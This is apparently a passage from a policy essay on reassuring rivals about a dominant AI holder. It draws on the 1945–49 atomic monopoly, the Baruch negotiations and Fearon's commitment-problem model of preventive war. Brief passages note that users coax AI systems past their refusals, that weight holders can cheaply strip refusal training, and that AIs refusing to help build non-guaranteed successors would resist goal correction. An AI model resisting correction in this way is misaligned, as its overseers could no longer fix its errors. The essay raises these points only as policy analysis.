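Foreign governments punish a promise-breaker by treating it worse in later dealings, but a dominant holder may not care. Its allies could object, but Yoder points out that their objections matter only if the holder needs those allies and they can credibly threaten to leave. The holder probably wouldn't need Canada, and Canada probably couldn't make that threat credibly. Patell and Guest think concern for reputation would still restrain the holder somewhat, because American leaders might prefer leading an admired and prosperous country to ruling as tyrants, but they doubt it would be enough.

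A government may also leave itself a way out. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states seldom tie their hands when they promise to fight, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let members stay out. A promise not to attack is different because a state would cause a war by breaking it, not by keeping it. But a government that expected unknown dangers from AI would still want exceptions, and a rival would notice them.

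Reducible costs depend less on anyone's willingness to punish. Quek gives the example of a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it carries out a threat of war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea by having the holder pay a deposit that it gets back if it does not exploit its lead. In the example, a deposit of 120 would leave an aggressive holder 20 worse off if it abused its power. They also assume that the holder loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, which would make even a sincere holder hesitate to pay it.

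Quek tested the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly", and rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at a low cost and 4.95 at a high one. Sunk costs and tied hands made a difference only when the cost was high, with high sunk costs raising the rating from 3.42 to 4.27. Installments had a weak effect. The results are thin evidence about how officials would judge an assurance, because the participants were members of the public judging threats in an imaginary dispute. But if foreign officials reacted to assurances in the same way, a gesture with high sunk costs might reassure them more than it should.

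Real measures often combine several kinds of cost. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observes that mobilising an army sinks costs and, by improving the chance of winning a war, ties hands. Patell and Guest suggest that voters might be angrier about a broken promise if the government had already spent heavily on making it believable.

### Making abuse impossible

A large forfeit penalizes abuse but leaves the holder able to commit it. A *foreclosure guarantee* would make abuse impossible or very hard. If it worked, the size of the temptation would no longer matter, and new leaders would be just as constrained as the old ones. It would also partly answer the complaint about domination, because it would remove some of the holder's power instead of giving the holder a motive not to use it.

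Patell and Guest consider two forms of restraint for AI. The United States could ensure that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities, such as designing superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Those capabilities might emerge as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Alternatively, the systems could have the capabilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even on the president's orders. No developer yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and users have repeatedly coaxed systems into doing things developers had tried to prevent.

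Even if American engineers solved this problem, Chinese officials would need to verify that they had. They would need to inspect the systems they knew about, while the United States would want to hide how it had built them. The inspections would have to be repeated, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) can undo much of the training that makes it refuse, at little expense. Chinese officials would also need to know that no other systems existed. To rule out a secret data centre, they might have to track large numbers of chips throughout the United States, an intrusion few governments would welcome.

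An AI system that refused to design weapons might still discover a new material or a cheaper way to make small aircraft, which American engineers could then use to build weapons themselves. A guarantee that covered every such discovery would forbid much useful research, including work on better batteries for ambulances, because drones use batteries too.

The guarantee must also hold for the next generation of AI. A system that will not help to attack China might still help to build a successor that will. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the guarantee, so that the guarantee passes from one generation to the next. But people may need to alter an AI's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and this scheme would deliberately make that hard. A method that could make an AI's respect for sovereignty permanent could also make a much worse goal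 permanent. Foreclosure conflicts with safety here, and it would be reckless to accept a less correctable AI to reassure a rival about the people who control it.

### Measures within existing institutions

Some proposals require no new technology. A *model specification* is a document in which a developer sets out how its AI system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American specifications could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and, to China, in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Officials could probably get round such a rule, but including it would still be a modest sign of American priorities. The sign would be stronger if the government adopted a public procedure for changing the specification, audited any removal of the rule and let very few people use versions without it.

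A rival would reasonably ask whether the armed forces used the published specification or a secret one. Spending money on making AI follow its specification would be weak evidence of restraint, because developers want obedient systems anyway. Governments would also disagree about what "sovereignty" means. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, so Beijing and Washington would disagree about whether an AI that helped defend the island was breaking the rule. The rule would also need an exception for self-defence, which a government that wanted to attack could invoke. Patell and Guest note that Washington partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran as the defence of another country, and could justify an AI-assisted attack the same way.

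They also propose giving Congress more control over first strikes, by which they mean attacks, nuclear or not, intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve wars, but presidents have often used "limited" force without that approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who does so must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers have avoided these limits by arguing that the 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

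A new law requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous machines might involve no troops and be over in an hour, so that definition could miss it. The notice rules for covert action leave another gap. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can inform only eight congressional leaders, and can keep the details from the full intelligence committees by repeatedly certifying that the circumstances continue. Patell and Guest propose setting firm deadlines and notifying more committees when covert action amounts to the use of force. Congress has passed none of the three recent war powers bills they discuss.

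Legislative control addresses the type shift problem better than the power shift problem. If Congress had to approve a first strike, a president who came to favour one would also have to persuade a majority of legislators. A law that required only consultation would do little more than give opponents a chance to object. Neither law would protect China if most legislators favoured the attack, or if a president with overwhelming power ignored Congress.

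The Pentagon guards its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can restrict reports on some of them to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending that option for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest appointing leaders with a record of caution and keeping up regular talks with rivals. Private assurances are easy to make, but regular talks would provide fresh evidence of American intentions when leaders changed, and might help Washington learn whether its other measures were working. Most of these steps bind the government, although companies build the technology. Rivals may not distinguish much between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw it as a sign of American state power.

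### Chips abroad, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

The more ambitious proposals would require the United States to give up some sovereignty, and Patell and Guest think the country is very unlikely to accept them today. They present these proposals as options for a time when preventive war looks like a serious danger.

A refundable deposit could be held in *escrow*, an arrangement in which a third party holds property until the others have kept their agreement. Reiter mentions an ancient version from the Peloponnesian War, when belligerents exchanged hostages whom the other side would kill if anyone broke the peace. If the United States deposited money, it could wait until the money came back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore prefer AI chips. The United States could keep many of them indefinitely in a country it did not control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If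 it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the United States could get its deposit back only some years after its AI had reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate a new international order.

The chips deposited abroad would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that they were. Their value would also fall if automated factories at home could soon replace them. The deposit could grow with the American economy, or it could consist of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as the original Declaration of Independence, though few governments would stake their survival on how much an American president values a historical artefact. An aggressive holder might also take the chips back by force. It would then have to attack its main victim and the host country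 at the same time, which is harder than attacking one of them, but perhaps not by much for a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Patell and Guest take the idea of *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, from the engineer Eric Drexler. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy attacked would be useless for a first strike. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons, are a partial precedent, but they do not restrain the government itself, as an active shield would have to. Rivals would need to verify the limits, make sure that nobody could remove them and check that the holder was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal.

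That last condition matters even more for missile defence. A nearly perfect screen of interceptors would free the holder from the fear of retaliation and so make its ordinary missiles usable, even though an interceptor is the most obvious example of a weapon that can only defend. A holder that added only defences to its present arsenal might frighten Russia more than one that added a few bombers. Yoder adds that defensive weapons are weak evidence of good intentions even when everyone can recognise them. Many hostile states will also buy them if they are the cheaper choice, and peaceful states will be reluctant to do so if they are more expensive.

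The shield must also be able to detect when an attack has begun. The holder might feed it false signs of an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might conceal a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would try to negotiate criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler limit would disable a missile whenever it entered a particular country's airspace, since the missile would only have to track its own location. But a missile that could not work in Russian airspace could not deter Russia. If the limit lifted after a Russian attack, the shield would again have to detect the attack.

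Under *automatic degradation*, if sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres or lock other valuable assets. The closest precedent is the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. If a party to the nuclear agreement reported a serious breach, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar vote could prevent a disastrous error, but a dominant holder might use it to escape punishment. The holder could also build new systems outside the scheme.

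An enemy could disarm the holder by faking the evidence of a first strike, so the holder would want near certainty before any large penalty took effect. Reiter finds that states have not tried to make their threats more credible by letting computers start a war, and holds that even the Soviet Perimeter system did not allow this. A machine that switches weapons off is less frightening than one that launches them, but leaders who feared a false alarm would probably be nearly as reluctant to install it.

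### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance would be very hard if adversaries were confident that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to use it against them. Reassuring them fully might take many overlapping measures and technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where adversaries are unsure about both American capabilities and intentions, which is the more likely situation.

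The simple model shows why uncertainty helps. The government in the earlier example gave even odds that the advantage was possible, that it was on its way and that the United States meant harm, so it put the risk to its survival at 12.5 per cent. If it rates the harm from war at 10 and from subjugation at 100, it should attack when the risk is above 10 per cent, and its estimate is only slightly higher than that. If American measures reduce its estimate of ill intent from 50 to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 7.5 per cent and attacking no longer makes sense. If the government had been certain that the advantage was possible and on its way, the same measures would have left the risk at 30 per cent, three times the threshold for attacking.

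Reassurance might also backfire, because a rival could take special rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. If the rules reduced the estimate of ill intent to 30 per cent but raised each of the other two to 70 per cent, the overall risk would be 14.7 per cent, higher than before the United States offered any reassurance. Patell and Guest recognise this danger but expect the benefits to outweigh it, because new rules are only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming. That judgement is more plausible well before a breakthrough, when rivals can still see the rules as ordinary caution. A government that waited until its rivals were alarmed would have to overcome their fear and explain its timing.

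Rivals may only need to believe in American restraint until they catch up. If they expect that to take five years, a deposit of chips might be enough, even if nobody would rely on it for fifty. Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is better than the alternatives, which include keeping AI capabilities balanced between countries or not building superintelligence at all. They also warn that rivals could use the fear of war to extract promises unrelated to their own survival. China could reasonably ask the United States for proof that it would not overthrow the Chinese government. But China might then say that it could not feel safe until the United States also abandoned Taiwan, and a holder anxious to be believed would find it awkward to refuse.

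## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American leaders had to decide what to offer the Soviet Union, a wartime ally they increasingly distrusted, and Soviet leaders had to decide how far to believe what they heard.

President Harry Truman appealed for trust in a speech in New York's Central Park on Navy Day, 27 October 1945. According to Time magazine, he said that the bomb in American hands threatened no nation, and that the world knew this from American conduct in two great wars. He called the new power a "sacred trust" that the United States would not violate, and he hoped that nations would one day cooperate well enough to outlaw atomic weapons for good. He then boarded a destroyer and reviewed 47 ships on the Hudson while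 more than 1,200 naval aircraft flew overhead.

The wartime record to which Truman appealed included Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which American bombers had destroyed less than three months earlier. He had private misgivings, and on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people, including "all those kids", was too horrible. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, recorded this in his diary, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, believes his account. It is better evidence of restraint than anything in the Navy Day speech, but Soviet leaders could see only the bombing and the warships.

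### Stimson's proposal

In September, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had recommended a different approach. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) expected the Soviet Union to start a secret and "rather desperate" arms race if the Americans and British kept the bomb to themselves. His experts thought the Russians would need between four and twenty years to build one. Stimson cared less about the date than about whether they would be willing partners by then. He thought that if the United States merely went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and try harder to catch up.

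Stimson had worried about sole possession since at least April, when he told Truman that it gave the United States "a certain moral responsibility" for any disaster that followed, and that the monopoly almost certainly would not last. At the Potsdam conference in July, he still doubted that America could safely share the bomb with a police state. By September he had concluded that demanding internal reform would only cause resentment.

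Stimson therefore proposed that Washington consult Britain and then go directly to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the other two agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the consent of the others, and the three might share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that this meant gambling on Soviet good faith and might let the Russians get the bomb a little sooner. He defended the gamble by saying his own life had taught him that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

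That may be true of a man who wants to deserve the trust, but Stimson gave little reason to think that Stalin did. His terms were more practical than the maxim, and would have given Moscow a veto, at least on paper, over the use of the American bomb. But the impounded bombs would have stayed in the United States, where Americans could have retrieved them, and Stimson proposed no inspections that might have caught a secret Soviet programme. He also wanted to keep small countries out of the first negotiations because he thought Moscow would not take them seriously, so Brazil could still have been dominated by three powers acting together instead of by one.

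James Byrnes, the secretary of state, opposed cooperating with the Soviets on atomic energy and expected the bomb to make them more amenable. According to a history by the US Department of Energy, Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was going to the foreign ministers' conference in London with the "implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". While Byrnes was away, Stimson put his plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. The discussion drifted from a direct approach to Moscow to whether to share information about the bomb. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people" and thought the government should not give it away without their approval.

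In polls taken later that month, some 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Stimson had not proposed to tell anyone how to make a bomb. His successor, Robert Patterson, supported Stimson's plan and noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that it left out the secret production methods. The polls therefore measured opposition to sharing more than Stimson had proposed, though many of the same people would probably have disliked his plan too.

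Truman had told Stimson that he agreed "we must take Russia into our confidence". But when he addressed Congress on 3 October, he named Britain and Canada as the first partners for talks and left out the Soviet Union. Byrnes's approach did no better. The London conference achieved little, and at one tense moment Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket". Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

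In November Byrnes consulted Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science adviser, who proposed that the United Nations control atomic energy in stages. Byrnes asked what the Americans would do with their bombs in the meantime. Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, suggested that the United States go on producing the explosive material. Once the talks reached a suitable point, it could announce that it would make no more bombs and store the material in bars for use in power plants. They thought this would be partial proof of good will. It could only have been partial, because the Americans could have turned the bars into bombs if the talks failed.

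### Which side would disarm or open up first

The American government published its proposal in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A panel whose leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer had worked out the details. The proposal rested on the view that inspection alone could not stop a state from cheating. An international authority would therefore have owned the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant that could serve a weapons programme (Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). If anyone else was seen operating such a plant, that alone would have been a warning. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the agreement broke down.

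Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to negotiate, presented an altered version of the earlier report to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, but *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and would have barred the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect them. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate after a warning, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

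Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June. That evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that he had read out a draft agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. According to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would also have had six months to pass laws severely punishing violations.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
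|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the authority and removes the veto over punishments, and the authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere | A treaty bans making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
| Next | The authority takes over dangerous plants and sends inspectors into every country, while the United States releases information in stages | The United States destroys its bombs within three months, and each country passes its own penalties within six |
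| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining know-how | A system of inspection and sanctions comes into force, subject to the Security Council veto |

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits, open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. In a war, those disclosures would have helped American planners choose targets. Moscow would then have had to trust Washington to give up its bombs, a step Baruch made conditional on an "adequate" system of control and on American constitutional processes. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much.

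Moscow could not have relied on a neutral referee either. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a later American version let the UN Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was complete, and most of the commission's twelve members usually sided with Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the threat of punishment included the possibility of atomic attack, which only the United States could have carried out until the last stage.

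Under the sequence the Soviet Union proposed, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. If inspectors later found a secret Soviet programme, Moscow could have vetoed any sanctions, and only Soviet courts could have punished the culprits. The United States was also demobilising quickly and, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe. Destroying the bombs would have removed its main counterweight to those troops within three months.

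The Soviet Union would also have needed some trust under its own plan. Without inspectors, it would have had to take the United States' word that no bombs remained, and American engineers would still have known how to make more. But Baruch's plan would at least have let the United States check Soviet compliance before disarming, whereas under Gromyko's it would have had to disarm first and check later.

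In February 1947, Gromyko defended banning atomic weapons before a control system was in place. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he argued that designing the system would take a long time, that eight months had already passed, and that a ban need not interrupt the work. He added that governments had managed to ban poison gas, so they should be able to ban a weapon that threatened civilians even more. The comparison was weaker than it sounded, because the 1925 gas agreement prohibited use but let states keep stocks, so each could still retaliate if another broke it. A press report headed *Atomic Energy Control* describes an earlier speech in which Gromyko said that only cooperation between nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace. Supporters of the majority plan later replied at the United Nations that if countries kept their own plants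 and material, any control system would be only as strong as their good faith.

Baruch had a stronger case on inspection than on the veto, which was the focus of much of his opposition. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because whatever the voting rules, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war. Baruch might therefore have conceded the veto without losing much.

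The two governments could also have tried smaller exchanges. The Americans might have handed over a few bombs when the uranium survey was complete and a few more when inspectors entered the first Soviet plant. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had come closer to this by proposing to transfer bombs and plants gradually once the authority existed. Smaller steps would have reduced what each side could lose at once. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so handing over three would have reduced its arsenal by a third and might have shown Moscow how few remained.

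The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept it from going further. In January 1947, according to the press report *Collective Security*, Truman said that the United States sought no monopoly in atomic energy and asked only for sufficient safeguards. Gromyko told the Security Council the next month that the American proposals came from a wish to secure such a monopoly.

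### How Moscow responded

Soviet leaders had started to respond to the American bomb before any of these plans existed. On 24 July 1945, during a break at Potsdam, Truman mentioned a new and unusually powerful weapon to Stalin. According to Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Stimson had wanted Stalin to hear something before the Americans used the bomb, to be frank with an ally. The Soviets took it as a threat. Marshal Zhukov, the Red Army commander, thought Truman's aim was "political blackmail". The suspicion had some basis, since Winston Churchill, then Britain's prime minister, was already inclined to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations.

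Stalin showed no surprise because his spies had already told him about the project. Zhukov recalled that Stalin told Molotov that evening to talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, about speeding up the work. In August, after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme. Stimson finished his memorandum only in September, so even an immediate offer on his terms would have had to stop a programme already under way, as he suspected.

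Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb, though it still needed uranium, reactors and an industry to build them. According to an account published by the Wilson Center, Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote the requests for information, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied material that the intelligence officers passing it on could not evaluate.

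Soviet leaders publicly played down the bomb to deny Washington any political benefit from it. Stalin told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov warned the following month that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" might be found on the other side too. Zaidi and Dafoe think Moscow hoped to use the negotiations to learn more about the American programme.

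According to the Department of Energy's history, neither side showed any inclination to change its position. Documents from Stalin's personal files suggest that the Soviet side moved slightly. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his country looked as if it opposed all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal from Molotov for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the change improved the Soviet Union's public case more than it reassured the Americans.

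It is hard to say whether a better offer would have succeeded. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to produce the failure, but they caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

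An earlier approach might have had a better chance. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on control. Neither took his advice. If they had, Stalin would have heard about the bomb from his allies before it existed, and not only from his spies. He might still have concluded that a great power needed its own bomb, whatever the Americans intended. A rival reassured about the holder's intentions can still want equal status, or the same weapon to use against others.

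The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In September 1944, Bush and his colleague James Conant had predicted that the American lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By 1949, however, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, and the test surprised most American planners. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

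### Theodore Hall's reason for helping the Soviet Union

Theodore Hall, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, began passing information to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1944, when he was about nineteen. Nobody prosecuted him, and his part became widely known only in the 1990s. In a statement published in Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's *Bombshell* (1997), Hall said he had worried about the dangers of an American monopoly if a depression followed the war. In 1998 he told CNN that a monopoly could turn one nation into a menace, as Nazi Germany had become, and that breaking it had seemed right. He also suggested that an American government with no atomic rival might have bombed China in 1949 or the early 1950s.

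Hall feared what the United States might become, and did not claim that it already meant to abuse the bomb. His fear is a reasonable one about any holder whose governments change. But he gave the information to Stalin, whose government had killed millions of its own people and was about to impose its rule on much of eastern Europe. Hall later conceded that he had been immature, too sure of himself and wrong about the Soviet state, though he still thought he had been broadly right.

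If a monopoly is dangerous because the government holding it may turn bad, it seems perverse to help a government that has already turned bad. Hall's best reply is that two hostile powers can restrain each other even if both are bad. That is plausible for direct war between them, but it did little for the Poles or Hungarians. Some historians also think the Soviet bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's attack on the South in 1950.

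Hall's method is also open to objection. He opposed one country's unchecked power over others, yet he made an irreversible decision for all of them, in secret and without their consent. Bohr had much the same fear and took it to Roosevelt and Churchill. Hall could say that Bohr's approach failed and that a junior physicist had no hope of a hearing. But he did not seek one, and in 1944 no American leader had yet threatened anyone with the bomb.

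He may have had little effect on events, because Fuchs was supplying much of the same information. If so, he deserves less blame for arming Stalin, and less credit if the Soviet bomb prevented a war. American restraint before 1949 does not prove him wrong, because the monopoly lasted only four years and he had feared a longer one.

### Calls to use the monopoly before it ended

Some people in the West drew the opposite conclusion, that the United States should exploit its lead before it disappeared. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would let no country outside a firm alliance have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's ability to make them before it became a threat. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, argued in October 1948 that the West should press its demands on Moscow while it alone had the bomb. He expected this to produce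 a settlement without bloodshed.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, repeatedly argued between 1945 and 1948 that the United States should use its monopoly to create an international authority with sole control of atomic weapons. He proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and said that if it refused, the West should put pressure on it, even at the risk of war.

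In the 1950s Russell denied that he had ever supported a preventive war. His defenders, among them the philosopher Ray Perkins, stress that he recommended a threat of war and expected Moscow to give way. In 1946 he did write that Soviet agreement was fairly certain. But in a private letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, he said he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He predicted that they would overrun western Europe and that most of its educated population would be lost, but he still thought the war would be worthwhile. He also hoped he was wrong about the Russians, and said it would be an immense benefit if the West could first become strong enough to hold its lines in Germany and Italy.

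Russell admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had supported threatening the Soviet Union with war, and accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. His admission settles most of the dispute over whether he supported preventive war. He did not urge the United States to attack without warning, and he preferred that the Soviet Union give in and accept international control. But by 1948 he expected it to refuse, and a war following that refusal would have been preventive because no Soviet attack was imminent.

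Washington had several reasons not to follow this advice. One of the most important was that it had few atomic bombs and limited means of delivering them. In July 1945 Stimson received a telegram with a forecast of perhaps three more bombs in September and seven or more in December. Production slowed after the war, and Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. Truman did not learn how few there were until April 1947, and the number shocked him. In 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers equipped to carry them, and these could reach most Soviet targets only from foreign bases.

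Even a much larger attack would not have decided the war. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that if American bombers succeeded in every planned atomic strike on 70 Soviet cities, Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent and as many as 2.7 million people would die. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

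Americans also had moral objections to preventive war. In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the secret policy paper NSC-68 rejected it, partly because it probably would not force a surrender and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned him, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. We cannot know how far these scruples would have held if the Harmon committee had promised a quick and easy victory. The choice also seemed less urgent than it was because the CIA believed the monopoly would last until 1953.

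### How far the comparison goes

The atomic monopoly was temporary and never came close to giving the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain in response, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet army could threaten western Europe whatever happened to Soviet cities, so Stalin could mock the bomb while he built his own. A state would have much less freedom to do this if the sole holder of a decisive technology could disarm it.

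The monopoly was also not a hard test of American restraint. The United States declined a war that its officers expected to be long and in which it might have lost western Europe.

The Baruch negotiations are a better guide, because the quarrel over who should go first did not depend on how many bombs there were. Any holder asked to give up its lead will want proof that others are not secretly catching up, and the others will hesitate to open their laboratories while it keeps the lead. Zaidi and Dafoe expect some of this to be harder with AI. Uranium is easier to track than AI, which many companies already develop and use for ordinary business. Hiroshima was also one reason governments took such radical plans seriously in 1946, and AI has not yet caused comparable destruction. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the period is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome,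 so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on the failure of the talks.

The largest difference between atomic weapons and AI may be how much a late start matters. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and still became secure, because a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from further warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. A country four years behind in AI might therefore build what the leader had when the race began and still be at the leader's mercy.

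## Why fear of a monopoly can lead to preventive attack

A government that expects to end up at the leader's mercy might sabotage the leader's data centres or go to war before the leader finishes, even if it would much rather have made a deal. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states ever fight when both would do better by settling. War kills people and destroys property, so there is nearly always some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why they fail to agree on one. They may misjudge each other, since each has reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its resolve. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which one side doesn't believe the other's promise because the other will later gain by breaking it.

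In Fearon's account, a commitment problem can cause a war between governments that understand each other perfectly and whose motives never change, so better intelligence or franker diplomacy would not solve it. Suppose Beijing and Washington agree about how strong AI will make the United States in two years. China is strong enough today to demand a good settlement, and the United States would grant one to avoid a war. But both know that in two years the United States could break the settlement and China could do little about it. Both would prefer a guarantee to a war, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, but the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

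Rivals can bargain even over a prize they cannot divide, such as world dominance. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that they could draw lots for it, with odds that match each side's chance of winning a war. Each would be as likely to get the prize as if they had fought, and nobody would die. The plan fails because the loser has no reason to accept the result. If the draw gave China sole control of superintelligence, the United States would still have its data centres and engineers, and could keep developing its own.

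### A worked example

In a simple example, a non-holder and its rival compete for a prize worth 1 in each period, such as territory or control over one's own affairs. The non-holder has an even chance of winning a war for the prize today, but only a 5 per cent chance in the next period, when its rival becomes the sole holder of the technology. War reduces the non-holder's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

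If there are only two periods, attacking at once gives the non-holder half of the total prize of 2, minus the 0.1 it loses by fighting, which is 0.9. The rising side can prevent this attack by conceding the whole of the first period's prize, worth 1. The non-holder will get nothing in the second period, because a 5 per cent chance of winning 1 does not justify losing 0.1 in a war. Waiting still gives it a total of 1, which is more than the 0.9 it would get by attacking.

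Over ten periods, attacking gives the non-holder half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. If it waits, the rising side still cannot concede more than 1 in the first period, because that is the period's whole value. After that, the non-holder can demand only what it could get by fighting from a weak position, which is 5 per cent of the remaining 9, minus 0.1, or 0.35. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.35.

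| Number of periods | Attack now | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.35 |

An equal split in all ten periods would give each side 5. The non-holder would prefer that to war, and so would the holder if war caused it any loss. But after the first period, the holder could cut the non-holder's share to almost nothing. The non-holder expects this, so it attacks.

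The figure of 1.35 assumes that the holder sets the terms and offers no more than it must. If the non-holder could instead claim everything the two sides gained by not fighting, and war also reduced the holder's payoff by 0.1, waiting would yield 1.55, still far less than 4.9.

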